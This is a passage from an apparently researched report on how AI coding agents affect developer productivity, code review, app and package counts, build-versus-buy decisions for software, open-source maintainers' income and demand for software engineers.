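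That finding of a slowdown is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they are the latest randomised evidence on developers' speed. With AI, the returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers in 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

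The true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Some worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. METR thinks developers had probably become faster since early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

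Developers' own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. People may use AI for jobs that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard for data that isn't very important, which saves them a lot of time but adds little to the project. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in value. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

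### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches a release, a packaged version of a program with its own version number. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Their data came from public records of the developers' work and from internal records of who used GitHub Copilot, supplied by Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. They also looked for traces of other tools in public projects, such as the instruction files that Claude Code reads.

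Developers who don't appear to use AI may be using it privately, so comparing them with adopters could hide some of its effect. The researchers instead matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They compared how the two developers' output changed, from 11 weeks before the adoption date to 30 weeks after. The table gives the results for weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimentation.

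| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents used interactively | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up the separate effects. No single group of developers showed the full gain, because the autocomplete results come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent results from people who adopted agents in 2025.

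People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different computers, raised commits by about 23%, far less than interactive agents did.

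The percentages also weight every developer equally, no matter how little they did before. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active. Total work therefore grew by less than the average percentage.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

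G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ is how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in its input, and ρ reflects how well the extra input can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3, and this value of ρ means that extra input replaces human effort poorly.

Autocomplete users wrote about 3.3 times as much code. Applying the formula at each of the five later stages gives about 9% more releases, and it would still give only about 9% if the amount of code were infinite. Once people at the later stages have more code than they can handle, additional code leads to almost no additional releases.

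The researchers chose the two values to match the autocomplete results, so the close fit doesn't prove the model is right. But interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the formula predicts from their extra code. This suggests the agents also help with later stages.

Some of the drop between code and releases may come from how the study counts output. If a team publishes a new version every month and agents double the number of features in it, the count of releases doesn't change. The gain in releases also varies by tool, at 29% among Claude Code adopters and almost zero among Codex adopters. And the study covers only public projects, so it leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

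### More apps but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people use the additional software. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, the monthly number of new apps had been falling for years, then recovered from about 42,000 in January 2025 to 60,000 in mid-2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000.

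Use did not grow with the number of apps. The total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months were flat or falling in all three stores. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

More new apps could help people find ones that suit them better, even if they don't use more apps overall. The rising share of apps without an audience doesn't rule this out, although Demirer and colleagues think it does. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that found a small audience would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200.

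The new apps may be worse on average, or people may not have time to discover them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it has barely a year of data from after agents arrived. Ratings and downloads are also poor measures of an app that someone builds for personal use.

### Review time, merge rates and failures

Inside companies, the extra code first reaches the people who review it. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 20 pull requests a week and its developers, with agents, start producing 30. After ten weeks, 100 pull requests are waiting, and a new one waits five weeks. The developers produce 50% more, but the team still finishes only 20 a week.

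The best independent evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The company took no part in the analysis. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

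AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes that affected everybody, and estimated a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance.

The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. Pull requests labelled as written by AI also changed about 56% more lines than others. If the theatre's waiting list in the earlier example had 56% more code, the job would take about 81 hours instead of 73, and the speed-up would fall from 1.37 to 1.23.

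He and colleagues found no sign that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Still, a merged pull request isn't a finished product, and they didn't measure what customers received.

Most of the wider evidence comes from firms with a commercial interest in the findings, such as Faros AI, which sells software that measures the work of engineering teams. In 2025, its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reported that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while companies' delivery measures stayed flat. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that in Faros's May 2026 data, which cover 22,000 developers, the individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. These findings help Faros sell its product, since a company that can't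 tell where its work is delayed is a likely customer.

CircleCI, which sells automated pipelines for testing and releasing code, has a similar interest. Powell and Schmitt (2026) analysed more than 28 million pipeline runs on CircleCI's service in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. Average throughput rose by 59%, but almost all of the increase came from the top teams, so a typical team may have gained very little.

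*2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, a survey-based report from Google's DORA research programme, found that teams using more AI delivered changes faster, unlike the year before, but that their software was less stable. Google sells AI coding tools, so its finding about stability carries more weight. Both findings are associations in survey answers, and teams that adopt AI eagerly may take more risks in other ways.

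The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) describes a model from a 2026 DORA report on the returns from AI. In the model, the change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a failure, rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. If a team also doubled its changes from 100 to 200 a month, its failures would rise from 5 to 12 a month.

The same post also reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, pull requests would have fallen by more than half, which contradicts the rest of the evidence here. The figures probably come from different groups or calculations, so the 242% is a poor guide to how much less reliable software has become.

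### Twelve applications in 12 days

The Craft suite, an open-source project to recreate well-known programs including Photoshop, Word, Excel, AutoCAD and the audio editor Pro Tools, is an extreme example of code outpacing finished software. Its makers set up 12 applications between September 30 and October 7, 2026. Malo and colleagues counted 2,633,601 lines of code and 11,760 commits over 12 days in the applications' public records, though some had imported earlier work.

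At least 61% of the commits credited an AI as co-author. Instruction files required the agents to work on their own and ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need more than two and a half working years to read all the code.

The makers labelled nine of the applications alpha and three pre-alpha, both early, unfinished stages. They gave the applications a median rating of 50% ready for real work. Press reports mentioned missing features and heavy memory use, and raised legal questions about whether the makers had copied protected work.

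A rating of 50% doesn't mean that the second half will take another 12 days. A word processor can open and save most documents after a week of work, but its makers may learn only from users that it ruins the footnotes in a long contract. The project could learn of such problems from the 2,075 outsiders who filed reports or requests and the 876 who proposed changes to the code. A person or an agent then has to decide which changes to accept. The 4.1 million downloads are weaker evidence of use because they include automatic updates.

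Malo and colleagues chose the suite because it was unusually fast and visible, so it isn't typical. It had more than 30,000 tests, so its makers clearly hadn't ignored quality. The ratings date from October, and the applications may have improved since.

### What would remove the bottleneck

In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a tool that boosts a late stage raises final output more than one that gives the same boost to writing code. Suppose agents write the code ten times faster and also cut review of the waiting list from 15 hours to 1.5. The job would then take 59.5 hours, making it 1.7 times as fast as without agents. If agents also halved the other 55 hours, the job would take 32 hours, making it about three times as fast. Work such as settling the requirements, designing the system and releasing it would still take 27.5 of those 32 hours.

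Agents are already taking on code review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Even so, the share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat.

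That is encouraging, but both measures are too coarse to catch a poor design that slows the team down two years later, or a security flaw that nobody has found. Some of the time saved may have come from checking less, rather than from replacing human review with equally good checks, such as the hidden scenarios some software factories use.

The GitHub data also show agents doing more than writing code. Agents working alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, probably because they can prepare and submit a whole pull request themselves. The agents in that study could not publish releases. Most were also much weaker than today's agents, so the gap between gains in code and gains in releases may already be smaller.

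Some of the remaining work will be harder to hand over to agents. Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies should look for places where people spend too much time, and that AI can help there if the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. At the theatre, an agent could easily take over the routine checks before each release. It would have more trouble approving a change to the waiting list's ten-minute delay, because only a programmer who has left knew the reason for it.

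## Mass production of software by its users

Someone who makes a small program for personal use can skip many of the steps that slow down a public release. If a theatre manager wants a script that sorts last season's sales by postcode, nobody has to publish it or support customers who use it. Faster coding can therefore make more difference to the script than to the theatre's ticket site, and people who would never have hired a programmer can now write such scripts themselves.

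### Loy's industrial revolution

Loy's essay *The rise of industrial software* compares this change to the arrival of factories. Software used to be expensive and limited in supply because it took a lot of highly skilled labour, which was scarce. Automation lowers the cost and eases the limit on supply, leaving people to supervise the process, check quality and improve how the process works.

Malo and colleagues tracked the lowest cost of getting a model to solve at least 60% of the 225 exercises in the Aider coding benchmark. It fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 in August 2025, a 39-fold drop, though solving an exercise is much less than building a working product.

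Loy also expects cheap production to create a market for goods that were not worth making before. Industrial printing led to paperback genre fiction, industrial farming to ultra-processed food, and cheap image sensors to video that people shoot themselves. The equivalent for AI coding is "disposable software", which its makers don't expect to maintain or understand for long.

Loy thinks people will want a great deal of this software, and cites the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more coal in total. Lower costs alone don't guarantee this effect. If the cost of a small tool falls from $2,000 to $200, total spending on such tools rises only if people make more than ten times as many. The app store figures in the previous section are a reason for caution, since the number of new apps rose sharply but their total use did not.

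Loy doesn't expect disposable software to replace all other software. New kinds of software still come from research and invention, which are expensive, and mass production then makes the results cheap enough for others to build on. Loy worries most about upkeep, and expects neglected code to accumulate with nobody responsible for maintaining it, much as factory pollution built up in places that had seemed too large to spoil.

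### Copying was already free

One objection to the term "mass production" is that software was mass-produced long before agents. A factory lowers the cost of making each additional shirt, but an additional copy of a web browser has cost almost nothing for decades, and huge numbers of people use the same one. Agents instead lower the cost of designing software, which is the cost of making the first copy.

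This reverses part of the analogy. Factories replaced tailored clothes with identical ones, whereas agents make it affordable to replace identical software with a program fitted to one person or office. These programs resemble spreadsheets, which people mostly make for themselves and rarely sell. Loy partly anticipates this objection by describing shared code, cloud computing and low-code tools as earlier stages of the same industrialisation.

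The difference also affects quality. A car factory can spread the cost of thorough testing over thousands of cars, so a factory-made car is often more reliable than a handmade one. A program with one user has nobody to share that cost. If the theatre's sales script counts refunded tickets twice, nobody else will report the fault or benefit from the repair. Cheaply produced software can still be good, but the work needed to make it good is harder to fund when each program is made for one user.

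Another objection is that coding agents belong to companies that charge for them. Programmers have long had free tools, so anyone with a computer could make software without permission. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* quotes Rich Harris, who created the web development tool Svelte, on how quickly it has become normal to pay $100 or $200 a month to write software. An office worker who couldn't program at all still pays far less than it would cost to hire somebody, but a programmer who used free tools now has a new cost and depends on one supplier.

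People also don't always throw away disposable software. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Steve Krouse, who considers vibe coding ideal for prototypes because code becomes a burden only if somebody has to maintain it. Krouse's worst case is a non-programmer who vibe codes a large project and means to keep it. He compares asking AI to repair code that its owner doesn't understand to "paying off credit card debt with another credit card".

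A reader's comment on *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* describes how temporary software can become permanent. The commenter's company gave AI licences to only about 20 of its thousands of computer users, and they produced hundreds of small "agents". Most are already forgotten, but some have become part of business processes, and the company has no good way to tell which ones are still needed. This is one anonymous account, but the same could easily happen at a theatre if the manager writes a script for one festival, a colleague starts using it for the weekly accounts, and the manager then leaves.

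### Who the new makers are

More people are joining GitHub, but the public figures don't show how many of them can program. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024, according to Malo and colleagues. Many accounts are inactive, and people who build on services such as Lovable may never open a GitHub account.

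Most of the software people make inside companies is small. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 13,338 respondents built software for their own organisation. Small scripts were the most common type, built by 77.3% of them, followed by internal tools for the team at 63.0%. Respondents could give more than one answer. They were mainly developers, so the figures include few managers and accountants who build their own tools.

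At Lucid, which makes diagramming and planning software, a product team looked at commercial tools for researching customer accounts, then built its own, called Archie, around its own data. According to the company's published account, the team also had to deal with usage charges, code review and security, and was unsure how it would maintain the tool. In a scientific case that Malo and colleagues cite, a physicist supervising an agent that was writing research software found a physically invalid calculation that had passed the numerical tests. The Lucid team and the physicist both knew exactly what their software was for, which helped the physicist catch an error that someone outside the field would probably have missed.

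Executives now build software too, which sometimes makes more work for others. Several commenters on *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* describe bosses who vibe code a prototype and hand it to the developers as nearly finished. One says that colleagues outside the development team now automate internal work that developers had never found time for, but that their requests for data access and changes leave developers less time for the main product. The company can therefore benefit less from a tool than the person who built it does.

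### Growth in packages, repositories and commits

Malo and colleagues gathered public counts of new software up to October 2026. Several of these counts cover packages, which are code that programmers publish for others to use in their own programs. "Show HN" is the label people use to present things they have made on the technology forum Hacker News.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
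| Yearly growth in new Python packages | 1% (December 2022 to January 2025) | 23% (since February 2025) |
| Yearly growth in new Rust packages | 19% (same period) | 123% (since February 2025) |
| Yearly growth in code uploads to GitHub | 15% (earlier average) | 80% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Show HN posts per month | 823 (early 2022) | 3,846 (average over the past year) |
| Public commits that credit an AI tool | About 0.8 million (September 2025) | 16.46 million (September 2026) |

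The number of new public repositories also rose by 67% in a year. Socket's *AI has taken over open source* describes a similar change in JavaScript packages, whose growth had seemed to level off before accelerating sharply again in January 2026. Socket sells security tools for users of these packages, so it benefits if the packages seem harder to track.

Growth in new packages varies by language. New Python packages grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT, so the recent 23% only returns growth to roughly its old rate. Rust's 123% is far above its earlier 39%. Malo and colleagues date the arrival of agents to February 2025, but the date that best fits the data ranges from August 2024 for Python to August 2025 for Rust. Growth accelerated whichever date they tried. It also accelerated among Python projects that published a second version within 90 days, so projects abandoned after their first version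 don't account for all of the acceleration.

More projects also aim to replace commercial products. For every 100,000 new repositories, the number described as an "open source alternative" rose from 3.3 in 2022 to 11.9 in the past year. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products and searched for free projects that do the same main job. Their broad search found 575, a third of them created after February 2025. The total is an upper limit, because they matched some projects by keyword and didn't test whether the projects worked. Only 45 had at least 50 stars and a description that named the commercial product.

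Narrow tools gained the most new competitors relative to the number they had before. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, a screen recorder, appeared after February 2025, as did four of the five alternatives to Smallpdf, a document editor. No new alternatives appeared for QuillBot, which rephrases text. People may ask a chatbot to do that instead. If so, a paid product could lose customers without anyone building a replacement.

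### Why these counts don't measure useful software

The 20-fold rise in commits that credit AI is the hardest figure to interpret. A commit credits AI only if the tool or the person adds the credit. Claude Code accounts for 87% of the credited commits, so a change in that one product's popularity or settings could shift the total. Copies of the same repository can also be counted twice. The real number of commits made with AI help may be higher or lower than the count, and counting commits doesn't measure how many programs work.

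Repositories are a poor measure for an older reason, which is that most of them attract little attention. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10.32 million of roughly 125 million GitHub repositories, or 8%, had ever received a star. Most of the rest were probably exercises, experiments and tools people made for themselves. A large increase in repositories could consist almost entirely of more of these.

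It is also uncertain whether these programs will be maintained. In a small group of alternatives to commercial products, the newer ones had a median of four contributors, compared with 167 for those that predate ChatGPT. Part of this gap exists because older projects have had years longer to attract contributors. But a company that adopts a program with four contributors still takes a real risk that all four will lose interest. It also can't assume that anyone has checked the program, since barely half of the vibe-coded projects that Hora and colleagues examined contained any tests.

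Public counts can also be too low because they miss private software, such as a tool the theatre might use every week for its accounts. The figures are good evidence that people are making and publishing more software. Whether it replaces anything people used to pay for depends on the costs that come after the first version.

### What it costs to build or to buy

Companies have long faced the choice between making something and buying it. With software they usually bought, because a vendor can divide the cost of development among thousands of customers, while a company that builds for itself pays the whole cost. Malo and colleagues set out what each choice costs over a period of T months. In simplified notation, the cost of buying is

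C(buy) = Σp + I + A + S

where Σp is the sum of the monthly payments, I the cost of connecting the product to the customer's other systems, A the cost of administration, and S the cost of being locked in to the vendor. The cost of building is

C(build) = B + V + M + Σ(h + m) + λF

Here B is the cost of implementing the software, V of verifying that it works, and M of migrating the old data. Each month adds hosting (h) and maintenance (m), and λF is the expected cost of failure. Building makes sense when

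C(build) + Δ < C(buy)

where Δ covers things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. It can favour either side.

The comparison is for one customer and one job. An office that uses a professional image editor only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds needs to replace those two functions, not the several hundred others. Malo and colleagues call the set of jobs for which building is better the "software substitution frontier".

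Suppose 20 people at the theatre use a shift-planning program that costs $15 a month per person, or $10,800 over 36 months. The theatre could have an agent build a simpler planner. Implementation, checking and migration would cost $3,000, and hosting and upkeep $120 a month. The theatre also allows $1,000 for failures, based, for example, on a 5% chance of a $20,000 problem.

| Cost over 36 months | Buy | Build, upkeep $120 a month | Build, upkeep $220 a month |
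|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $10,800 | – | – |
| Implementation, checking and migration | – | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Hosting and upkeep | – | $4,320 | $7,920 |
| Expected failure | – | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $10,800 | $8,320 | $11,920 |

If upkeep costs $120 a month, building saves $2,480 compared with buying. If upkeep costs $220 a month, building costs $1,120 more than buying, and the two are equal at about $189. If staff time costs $60 an hour, the $100 difference is an hour and 40 minutes of extra work a month. A manager could easily underestimate upkeep by that much, or never record the extra time.

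The result also depends on the other assumptions. With upkeep at $120, the theatre doesn't recover its initial costs until the 23rd month, so buying would be cheaper if it needed the planner for only 18 months. With 15 users instead of 20, the subscription would cost $8,100, again less than building. If the chance of the $20,000 problem were 20% instead of 5%, building would cost $11,320, more than the subscription. Somebody who can't read the code would find it hard to estimate that chance, and a shift planner holds employees' names, phone numbers and absences.

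The table also leaves out three of the costs of buying. If connecting and administering the commercial planner took $1,500 worth of work over the three years, buying would cost $12,300, and building would be cheaper even with upkeep at $220. Neither choice is generally cheaper. Even if coding were free, most of the cost of building would remain, because hosting and upkeep make up more than half of the total even in the cheaper version.

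Agents could also lower the other costs by testing and repairing the planner themselves. Malo and colleagues leave open how large this effect would be. They cite SaaSBench, a benchmark in which agents still struggled to configure and connect business systems with several components. They also cite Klotz's argument that cheaper development will mostly affect simple utilities and custom programs that give a company an advantage, while regulated and critical systems remain harder to replace.

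The theatre may benefit without building anything. If the vendor knows that the theatre could have its own planner for $8,320, it has a reason to offer a discount. At $11 per person per month, the subscription would cost $7,920, and the theatre should keep it. Malo and colleagues suggest that vendors may feel this pressure on prices before they lose many customers. If so, a count of cancelled subscriptions would miss the first effects.

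### Whether companies have stopped buying

The best evidence that some organisations have used coding agents to build software instead of buying it comes from a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, which received 1,719 responses from people at organisations in 97 countries in May and June 2026. In the results cited by Malo and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents let it build its own version.

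That is a lot of organisations but may be very little money, because a company that skips one product out of 100 counts the same as a company that skips 50. If a third of companies each skipped one product in 100, total purchases would fall by about a third of one percent. The survey also didn't measure whether the companies finished their replacements or still use them.

Among Stack Overflow's respondents who build in-house software, 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. This is lower than the previous figure but doesn't conflict with it, because that figure counts organisations that skipped at least one purchase, while Stack Overflow's describes what individual builders are working on. Most in-house building seems to add software that nobody would have bought, such as the manager's sales script.

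US national accounts show no move away from buying software. Packaged software, which vendors sell to many customers, rose from 46.3% of companies' software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. Software that companies build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The rest, custom software from outside suppliers, fell from 39.7% to 37.1%.

These accounts would probably not show an early shift. Statisticians value in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so if the same five developers built twice as much with agents, the figure wouldn't change. A planner that the theatre manager made between other tasks might not appear at all. The shares are also measured in dollars, so vendors could gain share by raising prices. The latest figures are for 2025, before today's agents.

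Installation figures are consistent with the national accounts. Homebrew, a service for installing programs on Apple computers, recorded 60,782 installations of the note-taking program Notion in its 2026 figures, up from 6,140 in 2019. AppFlowy, a free alternative, had 2.4% as many. Postman, a tool for testing connections between programs, faces stronger competition from the free program Bruno, which had 54% as many installations. Even so, Postman's installations more than doubled over the same period. Bruno also predates ChatGPT, so it is evidence that a free program can compete, but not that agents were the reason.

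Small freelance jobs may be more exposed than subscriptions. The freelance marketplace Fiverr lost 21.9% of its active buyers in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and its marketplace revenue fell by 15.5%. Fiverr's management partly blamed AI. Upwork, a larger rival, lost 4.1% of its active clients. Both companies also sell many services besides programming, such as writing and design, so these losses don't measure how many customers now build their own software.

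Companies seem to be skipping some software purchases, but there is no sign yet that they are buying less software overall. Malo and colleagues propose checking by 2028 whether more than 18.6% of in-house builders are replacing vendors, and by 2031 whether the most exposed vendors have had to cut prices or have lost revenue. They treat the near disappearance of paid applications by 2036 as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

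### A model of harm to open-source maintainers

Whether the theatre builds or buys its planner, the software will probably depend on open-source code, which anyone may use and change, usually for free. For features such as a calendar or a login system, an agent usually installs packages that other people maintain instead of writing the code from scratch. The theatre manager may never learn who maintains them.

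Maintainers often benefit from attention rather than payment. Someone who reads the instructions on a project's website may report a fault, hire the maintainer or buy a paid extra. Koren and colleagues argue that an agent cuts this connection. Their main example is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator reported in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although it had more users than ever.

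The economic model has four steps. A developer first pays to create a program without knowing how good it will be. If it turns out well, the developer decides whether to pay to publish and maintain it, in the hope of being rewarded for each user. Users then choose a package and whether to use it directly or through an agent. Finally, a larger supply of good packages makes the next program cheaper to create.

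The share of users who work through an agent is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

where ζ is how productive the agent is compared with direct use, and θ is how readily people switch. With θ = 3, an agent needs to be only about a third more productive than direct use for 70% of users to prefer it.

If only users who come directly bring any reward, the maintainer then loses 70% of it. Agents also make new software cheaper to develop, but in the model only by about 12%. Koren and colleagues calculate that developers would keep starting as many projects as before if the reward per user fell by no more than 11%, which is far less than the 70% loss.

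The table applies the model's formulas to this case, using Koren and colleagues' preferred values. In the first results column, only developers use agents, while in the second, 70% of users do too.

| Change from a world without agents | Developers only | Users as well |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that developers start | +16% | −74% |
| Packages that they publish | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of those packages | +5% | −5% |
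| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The technology is the same in both columns, and the harm in the second comes entirely from the lost reward. To prevent that harm, people who use a package through an agent would have to bring its maintainer at least 84% as much reward as direct users do. Alternatively, 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts.

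### Tests of the model

The paper's first version describes trends that fit the model but doesn't test it. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* reports later experiments with six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually supports maintainers. This is good evidence that a package's use can grow without a matching growth in attention. It doesn't show that maintainers then give up or publish less, which would cause the damage.

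The model predicts no change in published packages at first and a steep fall later, but so far new packages have multiplied on several registries. Some of the increase may be packages that nobody uses, which would hardly count in the model. Another likely reason for the mismatch is that Koren and colleagues keep the cost of publishing fixed, although agents can write the documentation and prepare the release. In their equations, the number of published packages depends on the reward per user divided by that cost, so if the reward and the cost both fell by 70%, the number wouldn't change.

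The assumption about rewards is also extreme. Many maintainers never earned anything from their users, and others work on open source as part of a salaried job. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly in employees' time. They also count reputation and job offers as rewards, and agents could reduce those too, but a salary from a company that needs the package doesn't depend on visits to a website. Projects like Tailwind, which sell extras to visitors, are probably much more exposed than packages that large companies pay their own staff to maintain.

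Stack Overflow shows how fast this kind of public exchange can shrink. Its users asked about 113,000 questions a month in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. The number had already fallen by 37% between 2017 and 2022, so AI doesn't explain the whole decline. But Koren and colleagues cite research that compared the site with similar ones where people had little access to ChatGPT, and attributed a drop in activity of about 25% within six months to ChatGPT.

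Agents can also harm maintainers by bringing them too much attention. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) studied 294 widely used projects with more than two million pull requests and reported issues. In 2025 the number of pull requests rose and the share that maintainers accepted fell. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% lower than expected from earlier trends. The comparison relies on timing, so other changes in 2025 may have contributed.

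In January 2026, the extra load led the project behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, to stop paying people who found security faults. AI-generated reports had reduced the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. Other projects now accept changes only from people they have invited. Afroz and colleagues warn that such defences also keep out newcomers, some of whom would have become the next maintainers.

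There are early signs of that problem, though not of a collapse. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) followed 11,097 repositories from January 2023 to May 2026 and compared those that had adopted coding agents with those that hadn't yet. Adoption made no significant difference to the number of human contributors, but newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points as soon as a project adopted agents and stayed lower. Reviews also became about 5% deeper, which suggests agents moved some of the work from writing code to checking it.

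Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share their subscription revenue with maintainers, roughly as Spotify pays musicians. Coding agents already identify the packages they install, so the companies could easily measure use. Payment by use would again tie income to use for projects like Tailwind, but it wouldn't give cURL's maintainers more time to read reports. It would also create an incentive to publish packages that agents install but nobody needs, so the companies would have to judge which uses to pay for.

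## Demand for software engineers and the skills they need

Agents make software cheaper to produce, which could either raise or lower the number of software engineers companies employ. If each engineer produces twice as much, half as many could make the same amount of software. But if lower prices lead customers to buy more than twice as much, companies will need more engineers.

### When cheaper software creates jobs

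Suppose that engineers' pay is the only cost of making software, that wages stay the same, and that companies pass on every saving to their customers. If output per engineer rises g-fold, the price falls to 1/g of its old level. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly customers respond. With e = 1.5, a 1% cut in price leads to about 1.5% more purchases. If e is constant, purchases grow by a factor of g^e. Each engineer now produces g times as much, so employment changes by a factor of

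g^e / g = g^(e − 1)

| Output per engineer | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.88 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 2 times | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 5 times | 0.45 | 1 | 2.24 |

Whether employment rises or falls depends on e, and g determines how large the change is. The gain in the first row is close to the 30% gain in releases that Demirer and colleagues calculated for all AI coding tools together. The last row would require agents to take over about four fifths of the work.

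The blogger dr0l3 argues in *Software Engineers Are Not Horses* (2026) that better models would make engineers unnecessary only if every bottleneck disappeared and demand for software had a ceiling. But the profession could shrink a lot even if neither condition held. If engineers become twice as productive (g = 2) and the elasticity of demand for software is 0.5 (e = 0.5), customers buy 41% more software but companies need 29% fewer engineers.

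The weakest assumption is that pay is the only cost. StrongDM's recommended spending on tokens came to about $20,000 a month for each engineer, which is as much as many engineers earn. If agents double an engineer's output but cost half the engineer's salary, the price falls by only 25%. Even with e = 1.5, customers then buy just 1.54 times as much, and employment falls to 77% of its old level. The result is the same if agents cost nothing but companies keep half the savings as profit. In both cases, e would have to exceed 2.4 for employment to grow.

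The formula also assumes that engineers build all the extra software. If the theatre manager builds the shift planner with an agent, that adds software without adding an engineering job.

Very little is known about how elastic demand for software is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, call it highly elastic but give no estimate. Their evidence is that US programmer employment grew from almost nothing around 1950 to millions, even as better languages and tools made programmers more productive. That suggests a high elasticity, but computers also became far cheaper and spread to new places over those decades, which would have increased demand for software at any price.

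The elasticity of demand probably also varies between kinds of software. It may be low for consumer apps, since people have limited time to use them, but a company with a backlog of tedious office work may want far more software than it can afford now.

### The decide-execute-deliver sandwich

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also argue that g will stay modest. They compare software work to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to build, the middle is execution, and the bottom is delivery, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. In June 2026 they wrote that agents had shrunk the middle layer but left the other two largely unchanged. A later version of Narayanan's diagram of these layers, which Fortune (2026) describes, shows the outer layers growing.

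If agents have already eliminated most of the time spent on implementation, making it instant would change little. Coding was often a small part of the job anyway. A 2019 paper found estimates ranging from 9% to 61% of developers' time. In SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions with coding agents, people asked for help understanding existing code more often than for new code (19% versus 13%). Only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in users' commits.

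They argue that the outer layers will last even if agents are good at the work. To decide what to build, somebody must weigh users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. Once agents can make one of these decisions well, every competitor can delegate it, so people move on to harder decisions that still give a company an advantage. Delivery needs people who answer for the result, and society can use law and professional norms to preserve that requirement. The engineer would then resemble a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

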